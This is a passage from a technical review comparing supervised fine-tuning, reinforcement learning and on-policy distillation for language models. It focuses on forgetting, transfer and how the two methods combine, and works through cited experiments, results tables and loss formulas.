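In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting over a longer sequence of tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven sets of questions about pictures, one after another. By the end of training, accuracy on each set had fallen below its best by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, which was not part of the training, the model scored 47.5 percent before training, 30.6 percent after SFT and 48.3 percent after GRPO.

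However, SFT learned one of the tasks much better, raising accuracy on questions about medical images from 21.8 to 62.2 percent, while GRPO reached 41.3 percent. SFT also used a learning rate ten times GRPO's. Training on the model's own samples doesn't guarantee retention. A model trained with ReMax, another RL algorithm, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro when the prompt asked for reasoning first, but gained 1.0 when it asked for a direct answer.

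Lai and colleagues agree with the other two teams that the KL penalty isn't the main protection. Without it, average accuracy on the seven tasks was 59.5 percent instead of 60.0, but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. Written reasoning wasn't necessary either, since GRPO without it averaged 59.4 percent.

The teams disagree about what does protect old abilities. Shenfeld's and Chen's teams both reject the explanation in the original 2025 version of Lai's paper, but Shenfeld's team describes that explanation as learning from negative examples, and Chen's team describes it as a particular way of estimating advantages. In the June 2026 revision, Lai's team argues instead that RL updates selectively. When all of a model's responses to a question earn the same reward, GRPO doesn't change the model, whereas SFT keeps pushing it towards the reference answer.

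There is little evidence for this explanation. Lai and colleagues compared how well the model learned from easy and hard questions, but they didn't measure forgetting in that experiment. When they removed the questions that the model could not solve at the start, about half the data, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. They consider this increase acceptable because training becomes more efficient, but the result doesn't suggest that the unsolved questions had caused forgetting.

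Selective updates may follow from training on the model's own samples. If a model already answers a question correctly every time, updates on its own samples cancel out on average, even in plain REINFORCE. Training on a teacher's answers keeps changing the model even then, because the teacher's distribution of answers differs from the model's.

### Keeping the samples and dropping the reward

RL combines the model's own samples with an outcome reward. On-policy distillation keeps the samples but replaces the reward with a teacher's judgment of each token. After the student writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the teacher works out, at each position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, usually by minimizing

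$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

If the student gives a minus sign a probability of 0.6 at some point in an equation and the teacher gives it 0.03, the natural logarithm of their ratio is about 3.0, so training strongly discourages the minus sign. Training changes nothing where the two models agree. But the teacher's probabilities may be a poor guide if the student's text has gone so wrong that the teacher would never have written anything like it.

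Agarwal and colleagues described the method for language models in a 2023 paper subtitled *Learning from Self-Generated Mistakes*. According to *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, and the developers of the Qwen3 models showed in 2025 that the method can be faster and more effective than training on the teacher's text. However, learning a task faster doesn't show that the skill carries over to other tasks.

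The teacher can be a copy of the student rather than a stronger model. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher gets the question and an expert's demonstration of how to answer it, while the student gets only the question. The student writes a response, and the teacher scores it token by token.

The researchers tested whether such a teacher is good enough on tool use. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right call for 42 percent of requests on its own and for all of them when it saw the demonstration. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and judged all of them valid. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the same demonstrations, so the teacher gave correct answers while writing more like the base model than the SFT model did.

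A student trained with self-distillation learned three skills in a row and kept the earlier ones. With SFT, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began. Shenfeld and colleagues also report that self-distillation generalized better than SFT outside the training distribution. However, the self-distillation student trains on text it wrote itself and also learns to imitate a version of itself instead of the expert's wording, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

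### One teacher and two sources of text

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated these two changes. In their main experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters taught one with 1 billion. The teacher supplied its full token probabilities in every run, but the responses were generated by either the student or the teacher. The researchers also varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence, and ran every combination three times on medical questions, science questions and Countdown with three numbers.

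Final accuracy and forgetting were almost the same whether the training text came from the student or the teacher. The best average accuracy was 72 percent with the student's text and 73 percent with the teacher's. On seven other benchmarks, the average score changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times as high. In tests of more learning rates on Countdown, the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison.

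*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* seem to contradict this result, but their experiments also changed the answers the model learned to give. Training on GPT-4o's answers moves a model towards GPT-4o, while training on its own correct answers keeps it closer to where it started. In the experiment by Piskorz and colleagues, both students move towards the same teacher. The results are consistent if a model's own samples protect old abilities mainly by keeping the target close to the starting model, and the source of the prefixes matters much less. This would also explain why SFT on the nearest correct labels caused even less forgetting than RL. It doesn't explain why SFT on the starting model's own answers caused so much forgetting, unless repetition was the cause.

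The teacher's responses averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had little chance to compound. Piskorz and colleagues also tried mathematics problems with responses of about 622 tokens, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student. In this setting, one version trained on the student's own text had the highest score on MATH500, but they ran each version only once and call the result suggestive. Reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens or more would test the compounding-error theory much better.

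### Retention without transfer

Most of these experiments start with an instruction-tuned model and measure what it loses, so they provide little evidence about whether learning from one's own attempts helps a skill carry over to new tasks. When Llama 8B was trained on Countdown with GRPO, it gained 60.4 points on Countdown and an average of 0.5 points on the other tasks, the largest average gain on other tasks in any of the six GRPO runs in the table above. The models kept nearly all their old abilities, but learning a new task hardly improved the others.

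Huan and colleagues found much larger gains outside mathematics after RL, but this was probably partly because their base model was also learning to answer in the expected form, which an instruction-tuned model can already do. The tests that Chen and colleagues used also differ considerably from one another, and training on number puzzles may do little to improve results on a safety test.

Piskorz and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training Countdown models on puzzles with three numbers and then giving them puzzles with four. Students that had trained on more of their own text scored 10 to 15 percent higher with either direction of KL divergence, and Qwen models showed the same trend. So the source of the text affected performance on harder puzzles, although it had made little difference to forgetting. The advantage did not reliably last. After 300 steps of RL on four-number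 puzzles, the best models were ones that had first trained on the teacher's text, even though their scores were close to zero when RL began.

*On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026) trains small models to rank search results by relevance. On data unlike the training set, on-policy distillation, which uses the student's own samples, beat distillation from a fixed set of examples. This result also favors the student's own samples, but it only weakly supports a claim about reasoning, because ranking search results is very different from working through a problem.

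In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy distillation passed on most, but not all, of a teacher's ability to handle longer problems. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained one copy with RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations and used it to teach a second copy by on-policy distillation. On those problems, the student achieved 93 to 96 percent of the teacher's improvement over their common starting point. On problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither had trained on, it achieved 76 to 86 percent.

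A model trained on its own samples can still get worse at harder problems, even within one subject. Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, which was already strong at mathematics, and used GRPO to train a separate teacher on each of three datasets, one of them grade-school problems. They then trained students by on-policy distillation, so both teachers and students learned from text they wrote themselves. The students reached 97 percent of their teachers' scores on the easier tests. On three sets of competition problems, however, the students averaged 8.6 points below the starting model, and the teachers averaged 11.4 points below it.

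These figures probably overstate the losses from RL. Wang and colleagues counted a test as outside the training distribution if any of the three RL teachers kept 97 percent or less of the starting model's score, so every test on which a teacher got noticeably worse went into that group. This problem affects a second experiment less, because its teacher, Qwen3-32B, was not used to sort the tests. Qwen3-32B was generally better than the students at competition problems, but the students still ended up 3 points below their starting level. When the researchers combined a more capable teacher with broader training questions, the losses disappeared.

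They also tested whether students can combine skills they learned separately. One student learned to program from one teacher and to handle long documents from another, and it improved on tests of both. On questions about long pieces of code, which need both skills, it did about as well as before training and worse than either teacher.

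## What else could explain the difference?

RL and distillation differ in more than who wrote the training text. Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment made it look unlikely that learning from wrong answers explains the difference in generalization. Researchers have also proposed that RL in effect skips the hardest questions, that the SFT loss gives too much weight to unlikely tokens, and that the two methods change different weights or internal features. Several of these explanations depend on how probable the training text already is under the model, so they overlap with the theory that training on the model's own samples makes the difference. The size and speed of the updates could matter regardless of who wrote the text, and many experiments have not kept them equal.

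### Questions that are too hard

GRPO learns mostly from questions the model solves some of the time, because those it always or never solves give no signal. SFT trains on every question. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose that RL generalizes better because of this accidental filter.

They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which read images as well as text. In one task, the model named the object in a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. The harder tests used artistic pictures of the same kinds of object (ImageNet-R) and photographs that tend to fool image classifiers (ImageNet-A). In the other, the model located the object that a phrase described.

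Before the main training, the model answered every training question eight times. Lu and colleagues called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal-sized sets of easy, medium and hard questions. These are the percentages of images the larger model named correctly.

| SFT examples | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
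|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Training on hard examples improved accuracy on ordinary photographs as much as training on medium ones did, but lowered accuracy on the artistic pictures by 14 points. Only 13.5 percent of the ImageNet training examples were hard for this model.

Filtered SFT caught up with RL. On the four tests with unfamiliar images or phrases, the larger model averaged 57.6 percent after ordinary SFT, 59.5 after GRPO, 60.4 after SFT on medium questions alone, and 61.1 after SFT on easy and medium questions. (The paper gives the last average as 62.1, but the four scores it lists average 61.1.) Filtering and SFT together also took about a fifth as long as GRPO on the ImageNet task.

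The result is less clear in other settings. Most runs trained only a small set of added weights. When Lu and colleagues trained all the weights of the smaller model, it scored 35.0 percent on ImageNet-R after ordinary SFT, 45.0 after SFT on medium questions and 50.6 after GRPO. When they used reasoning traces from a stronger model, GLM-4.5, ordinary SFT already scored slightly higher than GRPO, so there was no GRPO advantage to explain. Filtering for medium questions still raised the larger model's average from 53.9 to 55.3.

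Filtering also changed how often the model saw each example. Every main run had 600 updates, enough for one pass through the full set, so the larger model saw its medium ImageNet examples between two and three times. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition alone can help.

If the model misses a label eight times in a row, it probably assigns that label a low probability. The supplement to *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* confirms that hard examples had a higher SFT loss. Removing them brings the training text closer to what the model would write. When the traces came from an RL-trained copy of the student, Hou and colleagues got SFT to match RL, even with traces for thousands of questions that the model never solved during RL. This suggests that unlikely answers may do more harm than hard questions.

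The filter could also help because some of the hard examples in the supplement are ambiguous or noisy, a problem unrelated to the model's own samples. A wrong label usually gives GRPO no signal, while SFT trains the model to repeat the mistake.

### Tokens the model finds unlikely

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, blame the form of the SFT loss. (They are not the team behind *The Invisible Leash*.) They rewrite its gradient as if the model had sampled the responses itself:

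$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $y^*$ is the demonstrated response, and $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the sample $y$ matches it exactly and 0 otherwise. SFT then looks like RL with a reward for exact matches, divided by the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated response. Wu and colleagues argue that this division makes the update far too large when that probability is low.

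The argument is slightly misleading, because the model would also sample an unlikely response very rarely. The two effects cancel, so every demonstration counts once. In practice, SFT trains on responses that RL would almost never sample.

The proposed remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. A model computes a raw score for every possible token, then turns the scores into probabilities. If the demonstrated token has probability $p$, SFT pushes its score up with strength $1-p$, and dynamic fine-tuning with strength $p(1-p)$.

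| Probability of the token | Push from SFT | Push from dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

SFT pushes hardest on the tokens the model finds least likely. Dynamic fine-tuning almost ignores them and pushes hardest where the model is undecided.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 mathematics solutions. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 15.9 percent to 18.0 with SFT and 31.6 with dynamic fine-tuning, close to the 32.0 they got with GRPO. When they used both methods to train the model on the same set of its own correct answers, SFT reached 24.0 percent and dynamic fine-tuning 35.4. The form of the loss can therefore matter even when the source of the text stays the same.

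But these tests were all in mathematics, so they measure success on new math problems, not transfer to other subjects. The starting scores also look too low. Wu and colleagues report 31.7 percent on MATH500 before training and 64.9 percent after dynamic fine-tuning, but Kim and colleagues measured 60.6 percent for the same model without further training. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected format.

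The theory doesn't fully explain the method's success either. In the derivation, each example is weighted by the probability of the whole response, but Wu and colleagues found that the method worked only when they weighted each token separately. With whole-response weighting, the model's average stayed at 15.8, because the probability of a long response is close to zero.

Dynamic fine-tuning resembles training on the model's own samples, since it gives most weight to the parts of a demonstration that the model might have written anyway. It has a similar weakness, because a model can't easily learn a new fact if training gives little weight to text the model rated unlikely. On Natural Questions, the test of factual knowledge, the model scored 31.2 percent before training, 36.6 after SFT and 30.1 after dynamic fine-tuning.

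In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead limit the speed of each change, using GRPO's cap on how much more likely a token can become. Once a token is 28 percent more likely than under a recent copy of the model, it has no further effect on training until the copy is refreshed. A token that starts at 1 percent needs about 16 refreshes to reach 50 percent, if no single update overshoots the cap.

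They trained two instruction-tuned models on long mathematics traces. The scores are percentages, and the seven other tests include IFEval.

| Model | Training | Six mathematics tests | Seven other tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
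| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Proximal SFT | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

Instruction following accounts for 79 percent of the non-mathematics gap between the two forms of SFT for Qwen and 59 percent for Llama. Zhu and colleagues limited IFEval responses to 4,096 tokens, so unfinished responses may explain part of the gap. When they began training with a short phase of ordinary SFT, the IFEval score fell to 55.1 for Qwen and 33.1 for Llama. Ordinary SFT apparently does this damage early, and limiting later updates doesn't undo it.

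The limit applied most often to words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which the original models probably used much less than the teacher did. Slower updates preserved most of the models' abilities even though none of the training text came from the models themselves. The main comparison doesn't include RL from the same starting models, so it can't show whether slower updates close the whole gap with RL.

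### Where the weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after each stage of training. RL left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 percent for SFT. They suggest that RL may preserve old abilities because it changes so few weights.

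To test whether those few weights were enough, they repeated two training runs and froze every weight that had not changed the first time. For the run using PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.2 percent with freezing and 69.8 percent without it. The final weights with and without freezing also agreed to within 0.0001. But at a typical RL learning rate of 0.000001, a weight needs roughly a hundred updates in the same direction to move that far, so this agreement is less striking than it sounds.

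Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights to rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind proximal SFT) used a measure that accounts for rounding and still found far more unchanged weights after RL (36 to 92 percent) than after SFT (0.6 to 18.8 percent).

But most of this difference disappeared when they raised RL's learning rate. Their comparison includes two of the models that Huan and colleagues trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. RL left 68 percent of the weights unchanged and SFT left 19 percent, but the SFT run used a learning rate fifty times that of the RL run.

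The pretrained weights seem to determine where RL makes its changes, and rounding doesn't explain those locations. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models that shared a starting point but had different training data. In one layer, 55 to 60 percent of the weights that had changed in either of two models had changed in both, depending on the part of the layer. Chance would give 37 to 47 percent. The extra overlap vanished when they rotated the weight matrices without changing what the model computes.

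They report that SFT changes the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, while RL mostly leaves them unchanged. RL closely followed ordinary RL when it updated only the other, smaller weights, and did worst when it updated only the weights that contribute most. These experiments measure learning and distance from the starting model, not transfer. The closest evidence about transfer comes from Jin and colleagues' card game, where blocking SFT updates along the strongest directions somewhat improved accuracy under the new rule.

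Mukherjee and colleagues think RL changes few weights mainly because it trains on text close to what the model already writes. SFT on filtered samples from the model also changed few weights, and removing RL's KL penalty made little difference. Zhu and colleagues' explanation also starts from the small shift in output that each on-policy update causes, but the rest of it could apply to any training with small enough steps, including SFT on a teacher's traces at a low learning rate.

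### Features inside the model

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked at the models' internal activity instead of their weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on Huan's mathematics questions, once with GRPO and once with SFT on traces from a larger model.

They then used a sparse crosscoder, a small network that translates the activity of two models into a shared list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes them easier to study. The crosscoder learns how much each feature contributes to each model's activity. For each feature, the researchers divided the trained model's contribution by the total for both models, so 0.5 means that the models share the feature equally and a value near 1 means that it is almost unique to the trained model.

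Most features were near 0.5 after either method, but SFT produced many above 0.8, while RL produced few. This fits the smaller changes that other teams measured in RL models. However, half of the crosscoder's training text was science, mathematics and programming material with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, which may make features specific to the SFT model easier to detect.

Shi and colleagues also report that the most distinctive SFT features appear early and persist, while the most distinctive RL features keep changing. This comparison needs caution because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and they note that features with the same number in different crosscoders may not match.

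To look for a cause of transfer, they collected questions outside mathematics that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They kept the features that were clearly more active in the RL model on all five tests, which left 50 for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. Setting these features to zero made the smaller RL model fail 14 to 46 percent of the questions, depending on the test. Setting them to a high value made its base model solve 21 to 38 percent. The features also affected results on two tests that were not used to select them.

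The features clearly influence the answers, but the choice of questions makes the evidence look stronger than it is. On these questions, the RL model starts at 100 percent and the base model at zero, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. On LogiQA, which has four options per question, forcing the features on corrected 23 percent of the smaller base model's answers, about what random guessing would achieve. Repeating the test with randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to these features.

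They might also control how the model answers more than how it reasons. The smaller base model scored 20.1 percent on CommonsenseQA, which is no better than guessing among its five options. After RL, it scored 50.5 percent. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge. Their study describes what changes inside the model but not why RL causes the change, so either the model's own samples or smaller updates could be the cause.

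### Unequal training settings

Shi and colleagues attribute the differences between their models solely to the training method, since they trained the models from the same base model on the same questions. But the learning rate also differed, at 0.000001 for RL and 0.00005 for SFT. With the optimizers common in this work, the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move per update, so each SFT update could move them about fifty times as far. Huan and colleagues also used a learning rate fifty times higher for SFT, while Hou's and Lai's teams used one ten times higher.

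The learning rate can affect forgetting more than the source of the training text does. Piskorz and colleagues varied both, and the student forgot far more at the higher learning rate, whichever model had written the responses.

Learning rate can't account for the whole difference, though. Lu and colleagues gave SFT and GRPO the same learning rate, number of updates and starting model, and GRPO still did better on the unfamiliar tests, by just under 2 points on average for both model sizes. Shenfeld and colleagues tried many learning rates for each method, and SFT still forgot more for the same gain on the new task. But using the same rate for both methods doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In Lu's experiment, the larger model named 93.7 percent of ordinary photographs correctly after SFT and 90.8 percent after GRPO, so GRPO had learned less of the task.

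A model could also retain more simply because it has learned less. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* describes training image-reading models to solve jigsaw puzzles. SFT taught them quickly but caused severe forgetting, while RL was slower and preserved what they knew. But RL also caused less forgetting in some of Chen and colleagues' Countdown runs where the model had learned more than with SFT, so learning less isn't a sufficient explanation.

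The amount of training could also explain some of the difference. Shi and colleagues trained for one pass through the data with each method, but their batch sizes imply about twice as many updates for RL. One pass may also be too little for SFT, since Ren and colleagues found that some early drops in performance disappeared only with longer training.

The checkpoint from which RL starts also matters. Chu and colleagues actually compared SFT followed by RL with SFT followed by more SFT, and Jin and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on when training switches from SFT to RL.

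## What happens when the two methods are combined?

Developers of large reasoning models usually start with SFT, then use RL. SFT gives the model readable traces and useful habits for RL to reward, but it can also leave RL with less variety to learn from. The checkpoint that scores best after SFT therefore may not produce the best model after RL. Some newer methods instead add a teacher's traces during RL. In one comparison, this improved performance in mathematics and avoided the weak results in other subjects that followed SFT and then RL.

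### RL with and without a first round of SFT

DeepSeek-AI released *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version that September. The paper describes two models trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The developers trained the first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using only RL. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

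The second model, DeepSeek-R1, went through four stages. The developers began with SFT on a few thousand conversational traces, then ran RL on reasoning problems with an extra reward for keeping to one language. A second round of SFT added other tasks, such as writing. The last stage was RL on both reasoning and general requests, with reward models scoring helpfulness and harmlessness. These are the percentage scores after each stage.

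| Test | Base | RL only (R1-Zero) | First SFT | First RL | Second SFT | Second RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | – | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4 | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| IFEval | 58.6 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 20.1 | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

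The IFEval scores reverse the pattern that Huan and colleagues found in a much smaller model. RL alone made this model 12 points worse at following instructions, while a small amount of SFT made it 13 points better. This is probably because the SFT examples were conversational, whereas R1-Zero was rewarded only for correct answers and for using the prescribed tags. The SimpleQA scores fit the usual pattern better, falling after each SFT stage and rising after each RL stage. The stages used different data, so neither result is a clean comparison of the methods.

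Starting with SFT may also have hurt the model's performance even after RL. After the first round of RL, the model still scored below R1-Zero on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, and the finished R1 remained 4 points behind on GPQA-Diamond. SFT could have narrowed the range of approaches the model tried during RL. But DeepSeek-AI found that the reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance, so SFT may not account for the whole gap.

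### Why distillation can win on benchmarks

DeepSeek-AI compared large-scale RL with distillation, using the base model Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science, and another with only SFT on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
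| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation did better than RL on every test, but RL could still transfer better. The experiment compared RL on a small model with imitation of a teacher that was about twenty times as large and had already been trained with RL. This shows that a strong teacher is valuable, but it doesn't show that imitation is the better way to learn a skill from scratch.

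The tests also cover the subjects used in the RL run. They don't measure whether either model got worse at following instructions or could handle a changed rule. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, SFT also beat RL when Qwen was tested on competition mathematics, but it left the model far worse at following instructions.

Distillation may also give small models reasoning skills that they would have difficulty learning through RL. In DeepSeek-AI's early attempts, RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their performance on AIME. The models tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer.

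But a small model can sometimes improve without a teacher. DeepSeek-AI ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its pretraining data probably didn't include traces from such a model. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the instruction-tuned version. Earlier imitation is harder to rule out for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the pretraining data for its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

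### The best SFT score may not be the best start

SFT can teach a model habits that RL then reinforces, as it did with backtracking in Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model. The Decoder's *AI study reveals key factors behind LLM's long-term reasoning abilities* (2025) describes a study that found a similar result in Llama and Qwen models. SFT on long traces worked better than SFT on short ones and made later RL more effective.

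A higher score after SFT doesn't guarantee a higher score after RL. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 100,000 correct puzzle solutions generated by Qwen3-8B, using many versions of the SFT loss, and then gave every model the same RL training. The models' rankings after RL differed considerably from their rankings after SFT. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version of the loss that produced the best score after SFT produced the worst score after RL.

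That version trained the model only on tokens it already gave a fairly high probability. This may have shifted even more probability to the model's usual choices, leaving RL fewer alternatives to compare.

Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the teacher's traces and what the student will write during RL. Their method, PEAR, gives less weight to a token if the student would be unlikely to continue as the teacher did. In its simplest token-level form, the weight on token $t$ is

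$$G_t=\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

Suppose two tokens remain in the trace. The teacher gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The weight is the product of the student's probabilities divided by the product of the teacher's, which is 0.06/0.72, or about 0.08. The current token therefore has little effect on training, because it leads to text the student would rarely write. Over thousands of tokens, the weight can become extremely large or small, so the researchers keep it within fixed limits.

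Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 38.3 percent of logic puzzles on the first attempt when it was trained with PEAR before RL, compared with 13.1 percent when it was trained with ordinary SFT before the same RL. The largest gain in mathematics was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose pass@8 on AIME 2025 was 35 percent with PEAR and 5 percent with ordinary SFT.

The mathematics result probably reflects damage from ordinary SFT more than new skill. The same model scored 28.9 percent on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek-AI's own test, with one attempt and no further training. The two years' problems differ, but a model that starts at that level should solve far more than 5 percent with eight attempts.

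PEAR's success fits the theory that a model learns best from text similar to its own. But the main experiments test the model on the kinds of task it trained on, so they show that PEAR prepares a model better for RL, but not that it improves transfer to other kinds of task.

### Varied solutions before RL

SFT can also prepare a model for RL by showing it more ways to solve a problem. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) kept the SFT loss the same and changed only which correct solutions went into the training set. They used fixed rules to label the steps in each solution and summarize their order. They then built a diverse set by repeatedly adding the solution least like those already chosen, and a similar set by choosing solutions that were like one another.

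They trained OLMo3-7B on each set, then ran the same RL on 384 kinds of puzzle. For the 321 kinds missing from SFT, pass@8 was 16.9 points higher with the diverse set than with the similar one. The diverse model also did better on puzzles harder than any in either stage of training. Of all the test questions, it solved 1,133 that the similar model missed, and missed 53 that the similar model solved. The paper's figures imply that the diverse model solved about 2,300 questions in total and the similar model about 1,220.

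These were single runs. RL had included all 384 kinds of puzzle, so the result doesn't show transfer to a new kind. The selection method can also change which questions are used, so some of the benefit could come from a wider range of puzzles rather than more varied reasoning.

Zhang, Wu and Li suggest that variety helps by giving GRPO more groups that mix correct and incorrect attempts. If a model solves a question with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts is mixed is

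$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

At 50 percent accuracy, a model has no mixed groups if it always solves half its questions and never solves the rest, but 99 percent of its groups of eight are mixed if it solves each question half the time.

The measurements support this idea only weakly. Before RL, the diverse model had mixed results on 54.7 percent of a sample of 64 mathematics questions and the similar model on 46.9 percent, a difference of five questions.

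The comparison with a deliberately narrow set also makes variety look more useful than it would be in practice. On three public collections of traces, the researchers' selection method did better than random selection and every other method they tested. The relative gains were between 1.2 and 10.8 percent, so a score of 50 would rise to between 50.6 and 55.4.

The clearest evidence about transfer comes from varying the number of teachers. Researchers used SFT to train Qwen3-1.7B on puzzle solutions from either one or five teachers, then applied RL on a different set of reasoning tasks. The five-teacher version did better on all four mathematics benchmarks they tested, none of which had been used for training in either stage.

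But a better score than the one-teacher version doesn't necessarily mean the model improved. In a related experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with SFT on puzzles and then RL on mathematics. It scored 65.1 percent on MATH500 with twelve teachers and 34.1 percent with one. Ren and colleagues had measured 70.8 percent for the same base model before SFT or RL, so varied teachers may have mainly limited the harm from SFT.

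### Adding a teacher's traces during RL

Developers can use teacher traces during RL instead of running SFT first. One way is to add a correct trace to the group of responses that GRPO compares. If a model fails all seven of its own attempts at a question and the teacher's trace is the eighth response, the trace gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failed attempt gets −0.38, so the question still contributes to training.

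LUFFY, a 2025 method by Yan and colleagues, mixes teacher traces into RL in a fixed way. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging SFT and RL*, let the amount depend on how the model is doing. In their method, DYPO, the model first makes eight attempts at each question, and the results determine what happens next:

- If every attempt is right, DYPO skips the question.
- If every attempt is wrong, DYPO uses SFT on a correct trace chosen at random from its teachers.
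- If the results are mixed, DYPO uses GRPO plus a second loss that makes the correct attempts more likely relative to the wrong ones.

The second loss has the same form as Direct Preference Optimization, but the pairs come from the model's current attempts. Teacher traces made up all the training data at first and about 35 percent later, as the model solved more questions itself.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and two sets of science questions. ARC-Challenge contains school-level questions.

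| Training | Mathematics average | ARC-Challenge | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 18.2 | 11.1 |
| SFT | 44.1 | 75.2 | 24.7 |
| RL | 45.2 | 82.3 | 40.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 47.7 | 72.4 | 24.2 |
| LUFFY | 48.6 | 80.5 | 39.9 |
| DYPO | 52.5 | 81.8 | 41.4 |

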